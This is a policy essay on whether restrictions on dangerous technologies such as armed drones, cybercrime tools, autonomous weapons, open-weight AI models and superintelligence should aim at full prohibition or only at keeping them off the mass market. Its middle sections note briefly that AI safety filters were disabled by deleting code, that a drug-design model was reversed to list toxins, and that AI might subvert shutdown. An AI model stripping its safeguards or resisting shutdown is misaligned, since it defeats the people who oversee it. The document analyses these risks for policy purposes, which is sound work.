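# Keeping Dangerous AI Capabilities off the Mass Market as a Goal for Restrictions

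## How a dangerous capability becomes a mass-market product

Governments sometimes restrict a dangerous technology so that nobody has it, and sometimes only to stop it from becoming a cheap product that anyone can buy and use, even if some armies or intelligence services keep it. People who hold these different aims can disagree about whether the same treaty worked. The question comes up for weapons and hacking tools, and for artificial intelligence, where a capability can go from one company's laboratory to a free download.

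Armed drones are far easier to obtain than nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none are sold to the public. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the global inventory at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. In Colombia, drug traffickers buy commercial drones online for about a thousand dollars and attach homemade explosives to them (Michigan Public, 2025). The monitoring organisation ACLED counted one drone attack in the country in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The Colombian defence ministry's counts are very different but also rise steeply, from none in 2023 to 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025.

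*Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) distinguishes between closed and open technologies. Closed ones, such as nuclear weapons or jet fighters, are expensive, rare and hard to build, and usually depend on long government programmes. Open ones are cheap and easy to use, and their makers want ordinary people to experiment with them. *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, also by Cronin, adds that private buyers can find many of them on Amazon. A technology can move from closed to open. The internet and satellite navigation began as American government projects, and from about 1993 the US government deliberately opened technologies of this kind to commercial development.

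### From first demonstration to cheap product

Commoditization is the process by which a capability becomes a standard product that takes little skill to use and that many suppliers sell openly at a low price or offer as a free download. *Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), which measured the process in online crime markets, adds a test from economics. A good is a commodity when one seller's version will do as well as another's, so that sellers have to compete. One example in the paper is the booter, a service that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Customers do not much care whose booter they rent, and they no longer need to understand how the attack works, because "knowing what to buy" has replaced technical knowledge.

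The first people to demonstrate a dangerous capability usually have unusual skill or a rich sponsor. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004 with technology from Iran. Two years later it launched at least three more, one of them reportedly loaded with about 30 kilograms of explosives, according to *On the Horizon*, an article on drone terrorism from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Few groups could have done this without a state's support. Hacking began in a similar way, but without the sponsor. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a time when small numbers of fairly skilled people built their own tools.

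Imitators then need only reproduce the capability's effect, and they may find a much cheaper way to do it. The Islamic State had no government like Iran's to supply it with drones, so it modified shop-bought quadcopters. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in one of them killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the drone. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that by the following spring the group was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month. Armed groups in Somalia, Mozambique, Nigeria and the Sahel later took up commercial drones too, often for scouting and directing fire.

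Standard parts made the copying easy. The Islamic State's bomb-dropping device was a plastic tube with a release worked by a small servo motor, well within the reach of a capable high-school student. Rassler found that one of the group's purchasers ordered the same batch of drone parts twelve times in one day in March 2015, for a total of more than $16,000. The delivery address was a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a border crossing the group controlled. The orders appear to have been legal. Myanmar's armed groups have drawn on the same kind of supply since the 2021 coup. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones there partly to commercial components and freely available know-how.

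When several suppliers compete, a buyer doesn't depend on any one of them. The Islamic State's drones and parts came from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Investigators traced nine drones recovered from the battlefield, and none of the retailers they identified was among the nine firms that had supplied an earlier purchasing network. One company canceled an order for ten devices that detect GPS trackers because the delivery address differed from the one on the buyer's payment account. With so many other sellers available, a refusal presumably does little more than delay a determined buyer.

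The process ends with packaging the capability for unskilled users, reselling it and supporting customers, though not necessarily in that order. In cybercrime, support came first because the early tools were hard to use, and people began selling help with configuring them. Producers then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the help together as a service. Hughes and colleagues describe groups that now specialise in breaking into systems for others, or in renting out networks of hijacked computers. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) gives the example of a spammer, who once had to send the emails, find the address lists, build the shop websites, register the domains, take the payments and answer the customers, but can now buy each of these services from a different specialist.

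A dangerous capability does not automatically become a mass-market product. Van Wegberg and colleagues examined 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. They found offerings for most components of a cybercrime business, but the choice was narrow and the trade often small. Their conservative estimate of total revenue for the whole period was $15 million, a small sum given claims that cybercrime has been industrialized. Sellers did best with cash-out services, which turn stolen assets into spendable money.

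A criminal technology can stall before it reaches a mass market. Hughes and colleagues use a model from earlier work by Anderson and others, in which such a technology needs certain preconditions, must overcome barriers to entry, must find a way to scale, and can still run into bottlenecks, active defenders or a saturated market. Much of the difficulty lies in the routine work of administration, customer management and cashing out, which is hard to automate, especially while the police are trying to make it harder. The same researchers drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that generative AI had so far lowered the skill barrier very little. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI coding assistants. The paper dates from March 2026, so it covers early adoption and none of the models released later that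 year.

### Five ways to observe a market

Five market indicators give a picture of how far commoditization has gone.

1. Number of suppliers: how many independent sellers or publishers offer the capability. Researchers can count companies, trace recovered equipment back to shops, or count vendor accounts. van Wegberg and colleagues found 3,055 vendors of digital and miscellaneous goods on the marketplace AlphaBay alone, though one person can run several accounts.
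2. Number of buyers: how many people or groups acquire it. Illicit sellers do not publish sales figures, so the same team used customer feedback as a stand-in. For a weapon, the spread of attacks is a rough substitute. ACLED recorded drone attacks in 12 Colombian municipalities in 2024 and in 41 a year later.
3. Price: what a buyer pays for a version that works. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports underground prices of $150 to $8,000 for exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.
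4. Skill required: what the buyer still has to know or do after paying. This is the hardest to measure. The evidence comes from instructions, from the support on offer, and from watching whether beginners succeed.
5. Openness of sale: whether a stranger can complete the purchase. A public website, an invitation-only forum and a government contract are very different answers, and an observer can usually tell which one applies.

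Each of these can mislead. Some vendors who run out of stock leave the listing up and raise the price so high that nobody orders, which would badly distort a simple average. Open markets are also much easier to watch than closed ones. Deals that depend on trust tend to move to small invitation-only forums, so a low count of sellers may mean either that there is little trade or that it happens where researchers cannot see it.

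The indicators can also conflict. An AI model that one company publishes may be completely open and cost nothing, but it has only one original supplier, and using it to do harm may still require expert knowledge. There is no agreed formula for combining the five indicators into a score, or agreed cut-off for when a capability becomes a mass-market product.

### Two standards, one set of facts

Under the prohibition standard, a restriction succeeds only if nobody develops, holds or uses the capability. Under the mass-market standard, it succeeds if it keeps the capability from becoming a mass-market product, even if some states or groups still have it. Both names are labels of convenience and don't refer to established doctrines in arms control.

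Suppose a treaty bans a weapon, but three members keep secret stocks and one of them uses the weapon in a war. Meanwhile, no company makes it for sale, it has no market price, and no private group has obtained any. The treaty has failed by the prohibition standard but passed by the mass-market standard. People who disagree about which standard to apply could not settle the matter by investigating further, because they already agree on the facts.

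A restriction can meet the mass-market standard without meeting the prohibition standard, but not the reverse, because nobody can sell a weapon that nobody holds. Even so, the world can move towards the prohibition standard while moving away from the mass-market standard. For example, states might destroy most of their stockpiles in the same decade that a cheap home-made version appears online.

Restrictions on nuclear weapons fail if the standard is prohibition, because nine countries have them, but succeed if the standard is keeping them off the mass market. A ban on explosive-carrying drones in Colombia would currently fail by both standards. Chemical weapons, landmines and commercial spyware are harder to classify.

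Existing scholarship does not fully match either standard. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, count arms control as successful when it restrains how states develop, produce, deploy or use a weapon. They place success on a spectrum and observe that few agreements have no violations. This is more forgiving than the prohibition standard, but it still judges success by the behaviour of states.

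Applying the mass-market standard also requires deciding what counts as the product. Shops sell quadcopters, but not ones that drop grenades. If the product is the finished weapon, the Islamic State's drones were never on the open market. If it is the parts plus the knowledge of how to combine them, the drones were on the market all along. The second definition fits this case better because the modification was so simple, but it would not be the better fit for a weapon that takes years of expertise to assemble from ordinary parts.

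Nonproliferation is a related policy of stopping a capability from spreading to new holders while existing holders keep it. Its success is measured by the number of holders, mostly states. A tenth nuclear-armed state would be a serious failure of nonproliferation, but it would hardly change the market indicators, because private buyers still couldn't order a nuclear weapon. Conversely, drones can reach thousands of private buyers in countries whose armies already fly them without increasing the number of states that have drones. Cronin says that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "proliferate", while open technologies "diffuse", as radios and automobiles once did.

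Ordinary product regulation, by contrast, accepts that a market exists and tries to make the goods safer. The drone maker DJI, for example, requires owners to log in and activate a new drone, which lets the company match the device to the flying rules of the country it is in. During the battle for Mosul, the coalition fighting the Islamic State tried to turn the whole city into a no-fly zone for commercial drones. The Islamic State reportedly responded by altering the drones' software or covering their GPS receivers with aluminium, although Rassler was unsure whether this worked. Such rules can work well with millions of drones on sale, but if the drones themselves were the dangerous capability, those sales would be a failure under the mass-market standard.

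### The terms for AI models

Dual-use technologies, such as industrial chemicals and general AI models, have both legitimate and harmful uses. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that AI is dual use on two levels, because people can misuse a model directly and can also modify a model that its makers designed only for good purposes. Restrictions on such a technology therefore tend to hinder legitimate users, and *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) warns that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

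A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them, and users can remove the safeguards, sometimes with very little effort. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter.

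Structured access means offering a model only through a service the developer controls, so that the developer can vet, monitor and cut off users. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 to approved users was an early example. Shevlane says the aim is to prevent dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible while preserving safe uses. This is close to the mass-market standard, though he offers structured access as a way to deploy models, not as a test of whether a law has worked.

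Governments can also intervene based on how much computation is used to train a model. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A very large training run might take 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Because the threshold is based on training computation, a regulator can apply it before anyone knows how many people will have access to the model or how much skill they will need to use it.

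## The case for judging restrictions by the mass market

Nobody seems to have defended the mass-market standard under that name. Most of the case for it comes from people arguing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone activates them. An armed quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description is an autonomous weapon, but a drone whose pilot picks the target over a video link is not.

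### The Kalashnikov comparison

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015), signed by AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It predicted that autonomous weapons "will become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and much of the worry was about cost. Armed quadcopters don't need the rare and expensive materials that nuclear weapons do, so the researchers expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply. They expected the weapons to eventually reach the black market, where terrorists and warlords could buy them.

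The signatories feared a mass market in weapons, but they asked for a prohibition. They predicted that if any major power pushed ahead, an arms race was "virtually inevitable", and that the race would lead to cheap weapons for everyone. One can share the fear but doubt the prediction, since armies have kept nuclear warheads and jet fighters largely to themselves for decades, though they failed to do the same with rifles.

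Tom Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford and former Royal Marine, replied in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* on the day the letter came out. He thought a ban might hold for advanced systems, because few actors can build them and their factories and test programmes are visible, but found it "deeply implausible" for weapons that people can build in a basement. He also thought the Kalashnikov, and not the American M16, had turned up in so many small wars because of supply. The Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and after its collapse the rifles emerged in failed states and dictatorships. Simpson therefore wanted serious investment in arms control regimes, while Western armies kept developing autonomous weapons for defence. His history supports controls on what governments and factories supply, but gives less reason to expect controls to work on weapons people can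 make at home.

Later in 2015, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, three of the researchers behind the letter, replied to other critics that a ban can be worth having even if it is imperfect. They argued that the bans on poison gas, landmines and cluster munitions had limited the use of those weapons, even though the bans were partial or had been breached. Anyone who defends the mass-market standard needs a similar premise. But Russell, Tegmark and Walsh were writing about how often weapons are used, and a weapon can be rarely used in war and still be easy to buy.

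### A few hundred drones or a few million

The damage someone can do with autonomous weapons depends heavily on how many they have. As Jones (2021) pointed out in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, an army that buys twice as many guns must recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them. One person, however, can launch an entire swarm of autonomous weapons. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Russell described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Russell acknowledged that he was speculating about mass production, but this possibility explains why he classes such drones as potential weapons of mass destruction even though a single one is far less destructive than an ordinary bomb.

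Large numbers also make the weapons easier to police. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said in Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?* (2019) that these weapons have "all of the features that make arms control hard". An inspector can't tell by looking at an unmanned tank whether its software requires a human's permission to fire. Few governments would let the inspector read the code, and one that did could change it as soon as the inspector left.

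Scharre thought vast swarms of small drones were more promising to restrict. Humans couldn't review and approve a million targets, so a swarm of that size must be autonomous, and an inspector could tell without seeing the code. A country or an individual might build a few hundred in secret. "But if you're going to build millions of them," he said, "there's no way to hide that."

Inspectors will probably never find the hidden few hundred, which violate the prohibition standard but are tolerable under the mass-market standard. Inspectors do have a fair chance of finding the stocks that matter under the mass-market standard.

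The usual model for finding hidden drone production is the inspection system for chemical weapons, because chemical companies also handle dangerous materials in bulk for legitimate reasons. Irakli Beridze, who had worked in that system, told Breaking Defense that inspectors would need help from intelligence agencies, police and the industry itself. He thought AI might be able to detect a hidden production line by searching parts orders. But a drone workshop is easier to hide than a chemical plant, partly because chemical plants often smell.

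In a separate 2022 article, *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell conceded that there was no obvious way to stop people from making small numbers of autonomous weapons at home. He expected this to raise the death toll of an atrocity from the tens to the hundreds. He concentrated on swarms because they could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions. Since he saw no practical way to stop targeting software from spreading, he wanted to control the drones themselves. Manufacturers of civilian drones would check their customers and build in kill switches, and governments would watch for anyone accumulating large quantities of components. He noted that American rules already take this approach to uranium, limiting how much an individual can buy or possess.

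Both men had in mind a single owner with an enormous stock. If ten thousand groups each built 300 drones instead, the world would contain three million autonomous weapons, and no group would need a factory large enough to attract attention. No group could destroy a city on its own, but the weapon would be a mass-market product by most of the market indicators. Scharre's argument therefore applies better to preventing the largest attacks than to preventing a market. It also does little to address assassination, for which one drone may be enough. Russell worried about assassination too, because an autonomous drone has no radio link for defenders to jam or trace.

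A treaty could also restrict weapons by size. In late 2019 Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After some fruitless debate, they began to consider requiring a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would ban small antipersonnel drones but allow larger weapons. Russell found a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After an engineer in Russia invented a musket ball that burst inside its victim, the country's diplomats feared an arms race and called a conference, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. According to Russell, that ban still holds "at least approximately".

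A modern version would let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Private buyers are least likely to afford these autonomous weapons, so the proposal comes close to writing the mass-market standard into a treaty. Russell considered it better than nothing but preferred a total ban, partly because he feared that a limited one would weaken the moral stigma. He also expected a black market in the small weapons. A black market with few sellers and high prices would be a setback, but a much smaller one than open sale on Amazon.

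### What major powers will give up

Any of these schemes needs the cooperation of the states best at building the weapons. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 exchange of letters in Issues in Science and Technology, Robert Trager, a political scientist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained why a ban was unlikely to get that cooperation. Major powers generally do not give up a militarily important technology for which they have no substitute. They were willing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention because they had nuclear weapons, which they regarded as more effective for the same purpose. Having that substitute also meant that the other members' security did not suffer very much when the Soviet Union violated the treaty by running a major biological weapons programme.

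Trager thought better inspections would not solve the problem, because major powers have accepted only the less invasive kinds and have trusted them only when a missed violation would do little harm. He thought autonomous weapons would probably perform functions that no other technology could. If so, the major powers will keep them, and so will smaller states that worry about their rivals.

As an alternative, Trager proposed first preventing advanced autonomous weapons from spreading, then building norms against their use. He chose this order because he expected the norms to lose their power once rivals had effective versions and began to use them. He thought nuclear weapons had followed this sequence, and that without decades of nonproliferation there might be no Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. His plan would require the major powers to give security guarantees to countries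 that went without the weapons, and he acknowledged that it "might not work, for a variety of reasons".

Trager wrote about spread between states, but the same reasoning applies to private buyers. It is probably stronger there, because a major power can keep drone swarms away from gangs without giving up anything its own army wants, and would lose some export sales at most.

Russell gives a different account of why the United States gave up biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. Richard Nixon later became convinced that they would reduce American security, and he renounced them in 1969. Russell attributes the decision to the prospect of a cheap weapon in many hands, while Trager argues that the United States could give up biological weapons because it had a better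 weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Both accounts may be right, and we can't test whether Nixon would have made the same decision without the hydrogen bomb.

If both are right, major powers should be most willing to ban weapons that would be cheap for everyone and that the powers themselves can do without. Small antipersonnel drones might qualify, provided the powers could keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft, but autonomous weapons as a whole would not.

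### Keeping AI capabilities from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the most developed proposal of this kind for AI. They expect the great powers to hold back each other's most threatening AI projects through the threat of sabotage. Terrorists and small pariah states are less predictable, so the paper proposes limiting what they can obtain. It dismisses a voluntary moratorium on AI development for a reason close to Trager's: militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking.

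They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the recipient, officials would make inspection visits, and chips could check their own location and stop working if they were taken into a prohibited country. AI companies would protect their model weights against insiders and well-resourced terrorist groups. They don't ask companies for security that could stop a superpower, because they think this could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

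They think the public release of weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than theft by a rival superpower, because release permanently gives the weights to everyone rather than to one more holder. They therefore suggest an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist. For models offered to the public through a company's service, they recommend filters and identity checks, so that a working virologist could get answers that an anonymous user could not.

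Hendrycks and colleagues combine several imperfect measures so that the others stop most of what gets through any one of them. They also say that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use". It gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make power grids and water systems more resilient.

They do not want to restrict every dual-use technology, and they think technologies that help defenders more than attackers should spread widely. They put biology on the restricted side because cures take much longer to develop than new pathogens take to spread, and attacks on infrastructure because some power and water systems go years without software updates. What gets restricted therefore depends largely on who classifies a capability, and when. They say that some AI systems without safeguards could already outperform experts on numerous virology benchmarks in early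 2025. If benchmark scores were the test, their red line would already have applied when they proposed it.

Anderljung and Hazell are warier of restricting capabilities. They point out that societies usually deal with intentional harm later, by limiting the damage or punishing the culprit, because intent is much clearer by then. They think restricting a capability is warranted when these later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can target misuse without affecting too many legitimate users.

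One of Anderljung and Hazell's examples is software that designs toxic molecules. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxicity and reversed the setting. Within a few hours a 2015 MacBook had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, and the program predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Protecting a population is hard once someone has made such a substance, so Anderljung and Hazell support both restricting access to these programs and screening orders at the companies that synthesise chemicals. The case for restrictions is much weaker for fraudulent emails, because a message that tricks someone into giving up a password can look like ordinary marketing.

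The two researchers built the toxin program from public data and software, so a determined criminal could presumably build another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but still think it is desirable to reduce "the number of actors capable of causing harm".

### The arithmetic of access

A simple formula explains why a smaller number of capable people is worth having even when it isn't zero:

expected harm = number of people with access × chance that each misuses it × harm per misuse

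As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people have access to a capability, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year, and that each misuse kills 50 people. On average, there would be ten misuses and 500 deaths a year. If a restriction reduced the number of people with access to 100 and changed nothing else, the average would fall to one misuse per century, or half a death per year. The chance of at least one misuse in any given year would fall from more than 99.99% to about 1%.

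The restriction has failed by the prohibition standard, because 100 people still have the capability. It has also prevented 99.9% of the expected deaths.

The proposals above change different parts of the formula. Controls on chips and weights reduce the number of people with access. Identity checks and monitoring reduce the chance that someone with access will misuse it. Limits on how many drones one person can accumulate reduce the harm per misuse, which is why Russell was fairly unconcerned about small numbers of home-made weapons.

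The example works because the harm is limited to 50 deaths. If the harm were instead an engineered pathogen that kills ten million people, 100 people with access would still cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. That is a thousandth of the deaths expected if 100,000 people had access, but no government would accept it. For a capability like this, keeping it off the mass market isn't enough, even though the percentage reduction is the same.

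The example also treats people as independent. The average number of misuses doesn't require this if the 1 in 10,000 figure is right for each person, but that figure may depend on how many others have access, for example if one attack inspires imitators. The 1% figure does require independence. If all 100 people belonged to one army and acted only on a single order, the average would stay the same, but the misuses would arrive 100 at a time, once in ten thousand years. A hundred attacks at once might overwhelm hospitals that could cope with one.

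Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the people a restriction excludes are at least as dangerous as those who keep access. Hobbyists give up more easily than determined buyers such as the Islamic State's purchasers, who ordered drone parts from many companies in several countries. If the 100 people who still get the capability are the most determined ones, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of misusing it in a year, there will again be ten misuses a year. The restriction will have inconvenienced 99,900 people without reducing misuse. Good vetting has the opposite effect because it removes dangerous people first. We can't tell which of these has happened just by counting the people who still have access.

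The formula leaves out benefits, so a restriction can easily pass the expected-harm calculation and still be a bad idea. In any given year, about 99,990 of the original 100,000 people do no harm with the capability, and many of them may do something useful with it. Anderljung and Hazell compare the number of misuses and the average harm of each with the number of legitimate uses and the average value of each. They then ask how well a restriction separates misuse from legitimate use.

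### Autonomous weapons at the end of 2026

An early version of the weapon that the open letter's signatories feared has been on sale for years. In 2017 STM, a Turkish manufacturer with ties to the government, announced the Kargu, a drone that it said had face recognition and an "autonomous hit" capability. The later Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate, flies at 90 miles per hour and carries about three pounds of explosive. According to the UN, Kargus reached non-state forces, and fighters used them in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. Russell interprets the UN's account to mean that the drones hunted down retreating fighters autonomously. By 2022 he counted more than a dozen nations working on highly capable autonomous weapons.

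There is little sign of a mass market yet. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in select instances in conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. Campaigners have an incentive to describe the problem as already out of hand, so this is fairly good evidence, though it is a judgement and not a count of units made or sold. Some market indicators point the other way. A state-linked company advertises such drones, at least one non-state force has had them, and the skill required is probably falling, since Russell reported in 2022 that commercial drones could already lock onto a particular person.

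There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so a treaty can't be the reason they have no mass market. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for the discussions to move to negotiations, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

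The convention's review conference met in Geneva three weeks later. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Magnus Løvold, who reports for a legal advocacy group, described the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

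The final agreement gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument. States will decide only then whether it should be binding, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had favoured voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The presiding Swiss diplomat called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and the Future of Life Institute wanted to take the issue elsewhere, as it announced in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The issue could go to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or willing states could negotiate a separate treaty, which is how campaigners got the ban on antipersonnel landmines.

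Trager predicted in 2022 that these meetings would produce no agreement in the foreseeable future, and so far he has been right. The dispute that Løvold and JURIST describe was mostly about whether new rules would bind states. Countries do not need a consensus in Geneva to limit who can buy the weapons, or the drones that people might convert into them. Exporting countries could start requiring customer checks now, although a buyer turned away in one country could still try sellers in another.

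## The case that only full prohibition is enough

Some people think that a restriction on a dangerous capability fails as long as anyone still has the capability, even if it stays off the mass market. They argue that a single holder can cause a catastrophe, that a market stays small only if everyone treats the capability as taboo, and that a rule with exceptions for privileged holders is unfair and won't last. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the others.

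### The chance of at least one misuse

The expected-harm formula adds up every misuse, so by that measure a restriction that removes 99% of the holders does a great deal of good. But some misuses might be so destructive that nobody would be left to suffer a second. For these, what matters is the chance that at least one happens:

chance of at least one misuse = 1 − (1 − q)^N

N is the number of holders, and q is the chance that any one of them misuses the capability in a given year. Each holder refrains with probability 1 − q. If the holders act independently, multiplying N of these figures together gives the chance that they all refrain. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one doesn't. If q is 0.1%, the results are:

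| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Cutting the number of holders from 100,000 to 100 lowers the chance of a catastrophe this year from near certainty to 9.5%. That is a large improvement, but the risk recurs each year and adds up to 63% over a decade. A smaller cut may hardly help. Going from 100,000 holders to 10,000 prevents 90% of the expected misuses, but the chance of at least one in a year stays above 99.99%.

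*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can destroy it. To guess how many people could exploit some future genetic technique, Sotos counted the researchers who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, and found about 180,000. If each of them had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving for 39 years. With only 100 such people, that period would be about 69,000 years.

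The model therefore doesn't always favour prohibition. When each holder is very unlikely to act, restricting access is extremely valuable even if some people keep the capability. Sotos counted about two people who could already end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, and civilisation has survived so far. But restricting access is useless if one of the remaining holders is determined to act, because, as Sotos points out, a single person who acquires the capability in order to use it reduces the expected survival time to zero. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the model to holders who aren't equally likely to act, so that someone six times as likely to act as the others counts as six people.

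Sotos also thinks good defences would reduce the number of holders, because a pathogen that doctors can stop no longer gives anyone the means to end civilisation. But he expects defensive technology to lag behind.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

The one-holder argument is strongest for superintelligence, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects developers to lose control of such a system. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe without anyone buying, downloading or misusing it, even while the market indicators showed no market. In the formula, q becomes the chance that a developer who builds a superintelligence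 loses control of it, and N becomes the number of developers who build one.

Limiting the number of developers may not help much either, because their results are probably not independent. Suppose five developers each build a superintelligence, and each has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one developer loses control would be about 41%, and allowing only one developer would cut it to 10%. But if everything depends on whether current training methods can produce a controllable superintelligence, they will fail for all five developers or for none. The chance is then 10% whether there are five developers or one, and only allowing none would reduce it.

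Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence, and monitor every large cluster of AI chips. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues concede that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but make an exception in this case.

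Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, takes a similar position in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that export controls and tests before release are designed for dangerous tools, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives. As evidence that rivals could agree to a ban, he cites nuclear nonproliferation, since nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But nine states have nuclear weapons, so this is a precedent for rivals coexisting while a few states hold a dangerous technology. Miotti argues that superintelligence would be too dangerous for even a few states to hold.

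A ban also has to be hard to evade, as a lawyer argued in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans at every cognitive task. Multinational companies hire experts to keep them just inside the tax laws, and she guesses that they avoid about 80% of the tax those laws were meant to collect. She argues that society can survive this, but not an AGI ban that is "80% avoided". She adds that the law can't define the banned system as one that causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants thresholds as precise as the ones for nuclear materials, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

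The bills legislators have proposed so far aren't that precise. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the ban would cover AI that surpasses human intelligence, can overthrow governments or can subvert shutdown commands. A British draft, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government and other authorities.

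Developers can test whether a model resists being shut down, but it's much harder to test whether it could overthrow a government, and no one can run that test until the model has been built. Limits on training computation avoid this problem, but the lawyer regards them as a crude substitute that companies would learn to get around. Supporters also disagree about where to set the limit. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. This is a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues want.

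None of these proposals is close to becoming law. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government was instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

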